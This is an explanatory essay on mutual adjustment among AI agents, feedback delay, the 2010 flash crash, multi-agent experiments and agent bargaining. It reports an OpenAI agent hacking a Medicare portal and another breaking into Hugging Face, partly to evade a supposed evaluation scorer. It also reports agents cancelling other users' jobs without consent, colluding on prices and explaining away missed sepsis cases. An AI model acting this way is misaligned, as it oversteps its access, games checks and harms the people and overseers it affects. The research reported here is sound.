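The first supervisor solves the problem on day 1, but the figures still show 10 pallets too many for two more days, so the supervisor makes the same correction twice more. When the resulting shortage appears in the figures, the supervisor over-corrects that too. Each swing is bigger than the one before, and the most cautious supervisor does best.

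If x(n) is the error after n steps, k the share corrected each time and d the delay counted in steps, all three supervisors follow the same rule:

x(n+1) = x(n) − k · x(n−d)

*A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976) analyzes this kind of equation, which also describes animal populations that respond late to crowding. The error dies away only if k is greater than 0 and less than 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). With no delay the limit is 2, so a supervisor can correct the whole error at once, or even one and a half times the error, and it will still die away. The limit falls quickly as the delay grows.

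| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe correction per step | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.016 | 0.0026 |

The delay in this formula is measured in steps, not minutes. If a supervisor's reports take ten minutes and the agent acts once a minute, the delay is 10. If the company buys a faster agent that acts once a second, and the supervisor adjusts it just as often, the delay is 600, even though the reports still take ten minutes. The supervisor then has to correct less than 0.26% of the reported error each second. To avoid overshooting altogether, the correction has to stay at about 0.06% a second, which leaves nearly two thirds of the original error after ten minutes. So someone who learns late has to choose between a correction that is too weak to help soon and one that creates a new problem.

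A better supervisor than those in the example would remember the cuts already ordered and subtract them from the surplus in the figures. Engineers build controllers that do this, but it works only if the supervisor knows fairly accurately how the system responds and little else changes in the meantime. The supervisor could also order one large cut and wait until the figures reflect it. That works for a warehouse, but an agent that has drifted off course and keeps acting will make another 600 moves during a ten-minute wait.

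Partisans also have to deal with one another's corrections. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, extended the limit to two quantities that affect each other. Suppose one agent sets a shop's prices and another manages its stock. Cutting a price that is too high also empties the shelves, and selling surplus stock to a wholesaler pushes the price back up. If these side effects are as strong as the intended ones, the limit at a delay of ten steps falls from 0.15 to about 0.075. If a correction affected only the other agent's quantity, no strength of correction would be safe. Lindblom hoped that quick successive adjustments would make up for a lack of foresight. The mathematics is consistent with this when people learn the effects at once, but less and less so as the delay grows or the spillovers get stronger.

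### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets were a full-scale example of steps coming faster than feedback on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The most detailed account is the joint report that two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published that autumn.

At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, and prices had already been falling that day on bad economic news from Europe. The company used a program that sold at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. When the company had sold as many contracts in a day before, it used people and programs that also took account of price and time, and the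 sale took more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. At about 2.41 they began to sell what they had bought. Too few other buyers wanted the contracts, so the programs sold many of them to one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In 14 seconds, starting 13 seconds after 2.45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-Mini, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

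The selling program counted all of this as volume. A simplified calculation shows why that was dangerous. If 100 contracts change hands ten times, they add 1,000 to the volume, and the program sells another 90. If they change hands twelve times, the program sells another 108, which is more than the original 100, so each round of selling sets off a larger one.

The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause let people enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the rally. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators describe the same sequence. The sale can't explain the recovery, because the mutual fund company's program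 kept selling until 2.51, while prices were rising.

Many trading firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved suspiciously fast, and when they stopped, some individual shares had almost no buyers left. The remaining offers included stub quotes, which dealers post at absurd prices because they have to quote something and don't expect anybody to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40 a few minutes earlier, sold for one cent. Some other shares sold for $100,000 each. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes before. By three o'clock most prices were back near their earlier levels.

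That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% away from the share's earlier price. Somebody who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, but somebody who had sold one for $17 did not. CME Group later asked for standards that everybody would know in advance. Still, the cancellation reversed thousands of mistakes within a day. The trades could be undone, unlike the demolition of a house or the death of an elm, because the exchanges had a record of each one and nobody had yet done much with the shares.

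Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, that there was "no one culprit". He described how traders who profit from price differences between markets carried the shock from one market to the others within minutes. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that day that he never meant to execute. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

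Everyone involved was practising parametric adjustment, taking the market as they found it and doing what suited them. But pedestrians on Lindblom's busy pavement slow down when it gets crowded, whereas the selling program sold faster when trading got heavier. Each high-frequency trader was right to get rid of its contracts quickly, and each firm that stopped trading when prices looked wrong was right to do so, but together they left sellers with nobody to sell to. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation of events that lasted about half an hour.

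### AI agents and slow institutions

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. In a *Financial Stability in Focus* report of April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and all react the same way under stress. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Because these are warnings and the flash crash actually happened, the crash remains better evidence about markets than anything yet known about AI agents.

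On infrastructure, a 2026 Australian Government advisory warned agencies that the most advanced AI accelerates the consequences of weaknesses they already know about. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that the country's signals intelligence agency thinks AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from days to hours. An agency that takes three days to install each software fix would be safe if attackers took five days. If they took five hours, it would be exposed for most of those three days, even though its staff worked just as fast.

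An Australian case from the same year shows how long feedback can take. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the news site Information Age, reconstructs it from almost a hundred pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get private data from a health statistics institute. Then, between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data.

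| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office hears of it | about 19 September | 92 |

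OpenAI found the breach only by going back through what it described as billions of test and training runs. A person spending one minute on each run would need about 1,900 years to review a billion of them. The agent's speed, or at least the number of agents, therefore explains some of the first 54 days. It doesn't explain the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the breach but hadn't yet written to the Australians, or the day and a half the email then sat in an inbox meant for tips from the public. Much of the feedback delay was ordinary office delay, which a company or a government could shorten without slowing the agents.

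OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. He still called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026) and told the press that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). His government now plans penalties for AI companies that don't promptly notify it of such incidents.

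Lindblom would have expected Services Australia to be the watchdog here, since it owned the portal. But the agent deleted nothing, so the agency had no missing data to alert it, and the flaw stayed open for almost three months to any other intruder who found it. In another case that year, involving the AI company Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent spent days breaking in, and OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in ITnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. That case fits Lindblom's view better, though it is still a problem if a principal is the last to find out what its agent has been doing.

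Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue, much like Collingridge, that when harm spreads through connected systems, the case for intervening may weaken as the evidence comes in. Closing borders, for example, is far more effective before a disease has spread than after. They also doubt that manual checks can keep up with AI systems at scale, and think automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks.

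Acting early is hard to reconcile with Lindblom's advice to try something and see what happens, but it fits the supervisor's arithmetic, in which the strong correction is safe only while the delay is still short. The drawback is that some interventions will be unnecessary, and nobody will be able to prove which.

### When quick feedback makes quick correction possible

Delay causes the damage in all these examples, so speed should be harmless, and even useful, where the effects show at once. Electricity grids are a good test of this. The generators on a European grid all turn in step, at 50 cycles a second. When a power station fails, the others take on its load and slow down slightly, so the frequency falls. Automatic controls at each station detect the fall and raise output in proportion to it. Nobody sends an order in those first seconds. If the response is too weak, the frequency keeps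 falling, and every station can detect this.

This mutual adjustment happens at machine speed and works every day. A power station doesn't need to know which other station failed or what its neighbours plan to do, because the grid's frequency directly measures the power shortage. Trading volume in 2010, by contrast, was a poor measure of how many people wanted to buy. Grid operators also set rules for how strongly each station responds. These controls, too, can make the grid oscillate if they react too strongly or too late.

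Even on a power grid, some quantities, such as voltage, behave worse. On 28 April 2025, the voltage in Spain rose too high and some generators disconnected to protect themselves. Some of these had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Within seconds, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. Each disconnection was as sensible as a trading firm's decision to stop trading when prices looked wrong.

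Security agencies also see speed as an advantage for defenders. Cyber Daily reports that they called AI a vital tool for defending networks while urging organisations to install fixes faster. An agent that finds a flaw can help close it within the hour, and a test can show immediately whether the fix works. If an agent had checked Services Australia's public inbox, OpenAI's email would not have had to wait a day and a half for somebody to open it.

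An agent may be able to measure only part of what matters quickly. Suppose a lender's agent approves 1,000 loans a day. It sees within minutes how many people accept an offer, and adjusts its terms all day to raise that number. But it takes about 18 months to learn whether borrowers can repay. The agent's corrections are quick and accurate, and they steadily favour the offers people accept most readily, which may include those they can least afford. By the time the first borrowers default, the lender has made almost 550,000 more loans, and changing the agent's instructions won't help the people who have already signed.

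## What groups of AI agents do when nobody coordinates them

The lender's agent adjusts to its customers, whereas Lindblom's partisans mostly adjusted to one another. Researchers have now put groups of AI agents in the partisans' position, with a budget, a server or a market to share and nobody in charge. Almost all of these agents run on language models like those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on large amounts of text.

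### One agent for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closest to Lindblom's setting. In its 77 scenarios, several simulated users with no common goal each hand a task to an agent, and the tasks compete for something that every user needs. The paper compared a single coordinating agent that serves all the users with a team in which each user has their own agent and the agents can message one another.

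In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share one night's computing budget. Four of them might have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces) when the budget is 100 million. In another, four programmers want their fixes merged before a software release, but there is too little capacity to test all the fixes. In a third, urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic, which can see them in time only by moving someone's routine appointment.

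The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The third gives the percentage of cases in which the clinic saw the urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient it moved.

| Shared resource | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
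| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Testing before a release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

Teams that shared the computing budget without being able to send messages did far worse, reaching 7% and 2% of the best possible value.

Many of the agents did nothing. In teams of four, two or three of the Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point during the night, but in teams of sixteen only one or two did. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and on the Chinese model Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a night, while Opus 5 agents never did. Lindblom would have called this interference unconditional manipulation. The group's total was usually higher on nights when it happened, presumably because it freed part of the budget for more valuable work.

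The clinic agents had the opposite fault. When Opus 5 agents failed to get an urgent patient seen in time, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. This looks a lot like deferential adjustment, and as in Scharpf and Mohr's simulation, too little changed because the agents avoided harming others. Messaging didn't help either. Opus 5 agents that could only read shared patient notes succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for those that could also message one another.

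In the last setting, a group leaves a food order or a holiday booking to its agents, and one person has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of the teams' runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of them. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers just reran them. Letting only one appointed agent place the order did no better than a rerun.

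### One agent for everybody

The coordinator usually did better, but in the harder clinic scenarios, where a patient's details arrive over several phone calls, the Sonnet 5 coordinator failed in 40% of cases even though it had every fact.

Teams could also overtake the coordinator with a little guidance. Telling every clinic agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on what relatives report and book before the call ends raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. With four or eight researchers, a team with a lead agent told to rank jobs by value also beat the coordinator. Once the programmers' agents knew the release manager's order of priority, they did as well as the best teams with a lead and better than the coordinator. Much of what the teams lacked was therefore a rule about who goes first, which someone outside the team had to supply.

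A single agent also has trouble being loyal to several principals. If four researchers want almost three times as much computing as the budget allows, their shared agent has to drop most of the work, which means weighing one researcher's jobs against another's. A researcher whose jobs are dropped has no agent of her own to object. In the team she would have one, although in a team of sixteen it would probably be idle.

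Paliskara and colleagues could show that the coordinator chose better only because they had given every job a value. The agents didn't see these values but could infer their order from the deadlines and consequences, which users described truthfully. Lindblom's legislators had no such scale, and real researchers who knew that one agent was ranking their jobs would soon learn to describe every deadline as urgent.

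### When everybody picks the same server

Agents can waste a shared resource even if their aims are compatible. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), sixteen agents, each with one job to finish, chose between two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two.

In one test, the agents could see how many requests each server had accepted and rejected in the previous round. All sixteen chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, which had been idle, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. Each time, the rejected agents were correcting for the previous round, but they all made the same correction at once. This happened in each of the 12 groups. Groups that didn't see the figures finished sooner, because most of their rejected agents tried A again.

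In the main experiment, A broke down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as broken. Nine jobs remained with one round to go, and every agent saw a record of a successful request to A. This information was correct and useful, but four of the five models sent all or nearly all their requests to A, which could process only six, leaving B idle. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs.

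Selfishness doesn't explain this, because an agent that joined the other eight at A had a 6 in 9 chance of completing its job, while it would have been certain to succeed at B. The agents chose at the same moment, couldn't see one another and had identical information, so they tended to give identical answers. If each agent had instead picked A at random with a probability of 74%, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

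Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for. The average rose from 6 jobs to 7.25 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and from about 5 to 7.25 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Sol did worse when all nine agents in a group got the same number than when they got none. The numbers had almost no effect on two other models.

Lindblom could assume that partisans would differ. The pedestrians in his example have different errands, so they don't all step the same way. Copies of one AI model may all act the same way, so somebody has to introduce differences between them.

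### Why cleverer agents do worse when places are scarce

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents decide in each round whether to use something with a limited number of places, such as charging points for electric cars. If too many turn up, the system overloads and the agents that stayed away win the round. Otherwise, those that turned up win. Nobody tells the agents how many places there are. Johnson varied the agents and the number of places separately.

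Each agent uses a very small language model to forecast demand from recent rounds. It then either follows the forecast or does the opposite, depending on a disposition that can change. Johnson made the population more sophisticated first by mixing different models, then by letting agents learn from wins and losses, and finally by letting them sense others with a similar disposition and form groups with them. The simplest population overloaded the system least when there were few places, but the most sophisticated ones hardly ever overloaded it when there were many. The ranking reversed where there were places for about half the agents.

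The explanation is mostly arithmetic. The sophisticated agents sort themselves into followers and opponents of the forecast, usually three of each with one left over. Members of a group tend to act together, so they often seek places at the same time. The table simplifies this to a group of three and a group of four taking turns, and compares them with seven agents that decide independently, each turning up with a probability equal to the number of places divided by seven.

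| Places | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with overload, two groups | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Rounds with overload, independent agents | 32% | 35% | 36% | 36% |

Either group of three agents overloads two places but fits into four. Two opposing groups each contain about half the population whatever its size, which is probably why Johnson found the crossover at about the same ratio of places to agents with 11 agents and with 15. When places are scarce, letting the agents form groups reduced overload compared with learning alone, because a herd of seven causes more overload than two groups of three.

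Johnson's title should be read with some caution, because the simplest agents in the experiment had more information built in than the others. They turned up with a probability matched exactly to the number of places, so somebody must have known the ratio of places to agents and set all seven agents accordingly. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging points to run identical cheap software, but that software would need the same setting. The experiment therefore compares learning agents with a well-chosen rule. Johnson also programmed the group formation from outside, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would form groups on their own.

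The scoring is also odd because agents can win by staying away. With a single place, the system overloaded in about 92% of rounds, yet the favoured agents won 84% of theirs, mostly in this way. A car that stays away from a busy charging point avoids the queue but still needs to charge.

Larger models have the same difficulty. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), with four agents and two places, large models overloaded the system 72.5% of the time and small models 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for agents that decide by tossing a fair coin. The runs differed in more than model size, so the gap between large and small models is weaker evidence than the gap between either and the coin-tossing agents.

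Having fewer jobs doesn't harm every group of agents. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents spend energy on jobs that earn them energy. Halving the number of jobs shortened the time the larger models stayed active, but the three small models stayed active throughout. Two of the small models also became more efficient when cooperating, perhaps because a shorter list made good jobs easier to spot.

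### When sellers adjust too well

Agents that share a server harm the group by interfering with one another. Sellers can harm their customers by avoiding competition, as in tacit collusion, where competitors hold prices above the competitive level without ever agreeing to do so.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They were told to maximise their firm's long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or price wars, the agents didn't know that their rival was a computer program, and they could communicate only through their prices. They quickly and consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level. With one wording of the instructions, profits came close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. A slightly different wording, which mentioned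 that a lower price usually increases sales, brought prices down, though still not to the competitive level. The main result also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

An example with two bakeries can show why this happens. Each loaf costs $1 to make. Together the bakeries sell 100 loaves a day at $2, or 80 at $3. Each earns $50 a day if both charge $2, and $80 if both charge $3. If one cuts its price to $2 while the other stays at $3, it sells all 100 loaves and earns $100 that day. The other matches the cut the next morning, and both earn $50. The price cutter earns $150 over the two days but would have earned $160 by staying at $3, so a baker who looks one day ahead doesn't cut the price.

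Neither baker has talked to the other or broken a promise. Each has considered how the other will react and avoided a step that would hurt them both, so for the bakers the mutual adjustment has succeeded. But their customers pay $80 a day more for the 80 loaves they still buy, and some go without bread, while the bakers together gain only $60. The arrangement fails Kaldor's test, which requires benefits to exceed harms, because the people who bear the harm take no part in the adjustment. Scharpf and Mohr found the same problem when a small coalition gained at the expense of outsiders, but the bakers didn't need to form a coalition.

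#### What breaks the arrangement

The bakers' restraint depends on looking ahead and noticing price cuts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. The table shows how far above the competitive level prices ended up.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
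| One patient agent and one that considers only the present | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

When both agents considered only the present, they priced competitively. An agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a price cut. Pairing models of different sizes made little difference, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Prices rose with three sellers, although those agents took longer to settle, so a single extra competitor may not protect customers.

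Variety helps here, as it did with the servers. Customers have the most reason to worry in a market where every seller uses the same model with the same instructions and data.

#### Whether anybody enforces the high price

High prices alone don't prove that agents would punish a rival for cutting its price. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price by about 10% for one round. For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that enforces the high price would respond by cutting its own price.

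Of nine language-model agents that worked from instructions alone, only one did this. Others followed habits. Some changed their relative prices when Tran and Yu multiplied all the amounts by ten, which is like pricing in cents instead of dimes. That change would make no difference to a cartel that calculated its prices. Most agents that wrote about price wars in their notes never started one.

This is consistent with the work of Fish and colleagues, who used a different method to show that talk of price wars affects prices. They reset the market to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then set higher prices. A baker who expects a price war may keep the price at $3 even if the other baker would never start one. Customers pay the same whether or not rivals would punish a price cut, but the remedy differs. If the high price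 is only a habit, any seller that tries undercutting will profit, and one newcomer willing to do so may be enough to bring prices down. If rivals do punish cuts, the newcomer will lose money too.

Customers who send their own agent to shop may not be safe either. *Institutional AI* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned, without any agreement, complementary strategies for exploiting the biases of buyers' agents. The buyer's agent is meant to be the watchdog for the buyer's interest, but in this case the platforms and sellers adjusted to its predictable errors.

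### Teams in which nobody minds the whole

Agents on a single team have no such conflict of interest, yet they can still neglect a harm that any one of them would have prevented alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case is fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. In the test group of 100 patients, meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27 at $4,000 each. Discharging the rest at $500 each would still bring the average to $1,445.

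A single agent and a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, each wrote a program to detect sepsis. With the strongest model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the team's program detected was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two Opus models and 5 points or less with two weaker models.

The cause was largely what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where each person who sees an emergency is less likely to act if others see it too. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and each programmer wrote one. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data. When somebody did notice missed patients, the agents were more likely to explain the problem away or leave it to others. Whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried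 to fix it explained 84% of the difference between single agents and teams.

This is uncomfortably close to Lindblom's advice to leave some consequences to other participants. But the officials who closed Mill Street could count on the petrol station's owner to complain. The programmers' team had no such partisan, because all nine agents served the same goals and none was a patient.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't either. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead alone worked well with some models and unevenly with others, and the document alone helped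 only modestly.

Results were less clear on a second task, a program that recommends news articles. Most teams' recommendations were 12 to 17 percentage points worse on misinformation than a single agent's, but Mythos Preview's were only 3 points worse, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the first task and the smallest on this one, so a team's good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another. All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks were designed to force a choice between safety and cost.

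#### When more agents help

Teams can also do much better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same total amount of computing. The table shows how teams' average scores differed from a single agent's on four of the six types of task.

| Task | Agents working separately | Agents that discuss | Agents under a manager |
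|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −42% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes steps that depend on one another, and the team used its computing power on messages about a job that one agent finished in three moves. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already got more than about 45% of answers right.

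The last two columns matter most for Lindblom's purposes. Agents that discussed the work among themselves did better than agents under a manager on three of these four tasks, but the manager was better at containing mistakes. Errors grew about 17-fold among separate agents and about 4-fold under a manager, by a measure based on the extra work that failed coordination caused.

#### Sixty-four agents and the French flag

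*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studies how beliefs spread through a group. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag, and pairs of agents tell each other which country they think it is. With agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, average accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. In one example with France's flag, 4 agents had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag has vertical stripes of red, white and red.

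Some pieces of a flag identify it, some mislead and many fit several flags. If 20% of pieces clearly show France and 3% seem to show Peru, the chance that nobody in a group holds a decisive piece is 41% with four agents and 3% with sixteen. But the chance that somebody holds a misleading piece rises from 11% with four agents to 39% with sixteen and 86% with sixty-four. Agents with a clear piece mostly stick to their answer, right or wrong, and those with a doubtful piece copy whoever they hear. A large group therefore usually contains a few stubborn agents on each side who keep winning back the undecided.

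Interviewed in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026), Pavlova compared the camps to large groups of people, who mostly talk to those who already agree with them. In the mathematical model, camps form even though agents are paired at random. More evidence alone would keep raising average accuracy, so the model needs something else to explain why accuracy falls. Pavlova and Tanaka suggest that agents with doubtful pieces sometimes lean towards the wrong flag.

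They also argue that a split may be less dangerous than a false consensus, because some of the group still holds the right answer. Their real-world example is the break-in at Hugging Face. A few of OpenAI's agents wrongly concluded from a research paper that an automated scorer would disqualify certain solutions. The idea spread through the agents' message board, and the effort to evade the nonexistent check helped motivate the attack. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did and so offered little protection.

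Group size can change which option agents settle on, even when no option is correct. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025), random pairs of agents score points for choosing the same word, with no reward for agreement across the whole group. According to NERDS, the research group that announced the published version, changing only the number of agents can make the group settle on the opposite of what each agent would choose alone.

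### Partisans, teams and central alternatives

An experiment can test Lindblom's claim that mutual adjustment often beats central coordination only if it has both a central authority and partisans with different aims. Most of these experiments have only one of the two.

| Experiment | Aims of the agents | Central alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, testing, clinic and group orders | Different, one user each | One agent for all users |
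| Two servers | Different, one job each | Only the calculated best assignment |
| Limited places | Different, each agent scored separately | None, only a rule tuned to the number of places |
| Price setting | Different, competing firms | A monopolist, as a benchmark |
| Sepsis and news programs | The same | One agent doing the whole job |
| Financial, web, office and planning tasks | The same | One agent, or a manager |
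| Flag game | The same | A manager, tested in groups of eight |

In the pricing experiments, a central authority would not have helped customers if it had belonged to the sellers. The worst case for customers is a monopolist who controls both firms, and competing agents harm the public to the extent that they act like one. The sellers' failure to coordinate protected customers.

Results from teams with a common goal also need careful interpretation because nobody on such a team is a partisan in Lindblom's sense. The missed sepsis cases are therefore evidence about dividing up work, which Lindblom distinguished from mutual adjustment.

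The experiments of Paliskara and colleagues are therefore the only direct comparison left, and they mostly favour the central agent, but their coordinator received every user's request in full. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes a simulated defence game in which language models steer a team of defenders against intruders while the network loses messages, limits radio range or carries false reports. As the network got worse, the team led by a commander suffered most and the team that decided by consensus suffered least. Concentrating power in a weak model was also risky, and giving a cheap model more authority to decide raised breaches by 38 percentage points.

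## Whether agents make bargaining cheap enough for everyone to take part

In most of those experiments the agents had to divide something scarce. The hopeful case for AI agents rests more on deals that nobody makes today because arranging them takes more time and money than they are worth. Lindblom accepted that only a few partisans can negotiate at once and that the rest would adjust without talking. If agents could negotiate for everybody, mutual adjustment could include people who never had time for a meeting or money for a lawyer.

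### The Coase theorem on a noisy street

Suppose a builder would save $60,000 by working until ten at night for a month. Forty households live on the street. Thirty would put up with the noise for $500 each, nine with small children would want $2,000 each, and a nurse who sleeps before her night shifts would want $7,000. The noise does $40,000 of harm in total, which is $20,000 less than the builder would save.

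The Coase theorem predicts that the builder will work late whichever side has the legal right. If the households have a right to quiet, the builder can pay them $40,000 and still gain $20,000. If the builder has a right to make noise, the households would have to offer at least $60,000 to stop it, and quiet isn't worth that much to them.

This requires negotiation among everybody affected to cost nothing, the law to be clear about who has the right, and nobody's choice to depend on how rich they are. Agents could help most with the cost of negotiating. Suppose that visits, letters and a lawyer come to $600 for each of 40 households. The total of $24,000 is more than the deal would gain, so nobody tries, and the town council instead bans building work after six on every street. If an agent could settle with each household for $5, the whole negotiation would cost $200.

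### Krier's proposal

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines that everyone has an agent that learns, through long conversations, what its owner wants, can tolerate and would pay for. The agents then make millions of small deals in the background. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

In one of Krier's examples, a child on your street has asthma, so your agent quotes a high price for diesel trucks to drive past. A delivery company's agent then decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agent drops the price at once. Airlines serve nuts to everybody or to nobody because they can't tell a dangerous allergy from a mild dislike, and Krier thinks agents could settle this flight by flight. He also imagines 10,000 people near a factory forming a coalition almost instantly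 and naming one price for accepting more pollution.

Much like Lindblom, Krier objects that planners can't know what people on the spot know, so their rules are crude. But Lindblom's partisans also used votes, favours and threats, while Krier relies mainly on compensation, one of Lindblom's twelve methods. Krier reserves some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, for a separate procedure in which everybody has an equal vote. As for whether anyone can guarantee that agents will serve their owners faithfully, he says people will have to muddle through.

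In this scheme, the state keeps a smaller but essential role, which Krier calls "framework guarantor". It defines property rights, runs the courts that make the delivery company pay, and might give poorer people vouchers for an agent, much as governments pay for public defenders. It also bans acts that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen.

### What economists expect

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make a more cautious version of the argument. They point out that agents may soon learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. Agents also don't get tired or impatient, so they can start early and negotiate with many parties at once. They leave open whether people will be better off overall.

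For Krier's purposes, agents only have to bargain about as well as people do, at a much lower cost. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents running on the older models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro played the same trading game as people and achieved 62% of the available gains, against 59% for the people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested the idea with real goods in its San Francisco office, where agents interviewed employees and then bought and sold for them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in a week. The average deal was worth about $22, far too little to justify paying a human negotiator.

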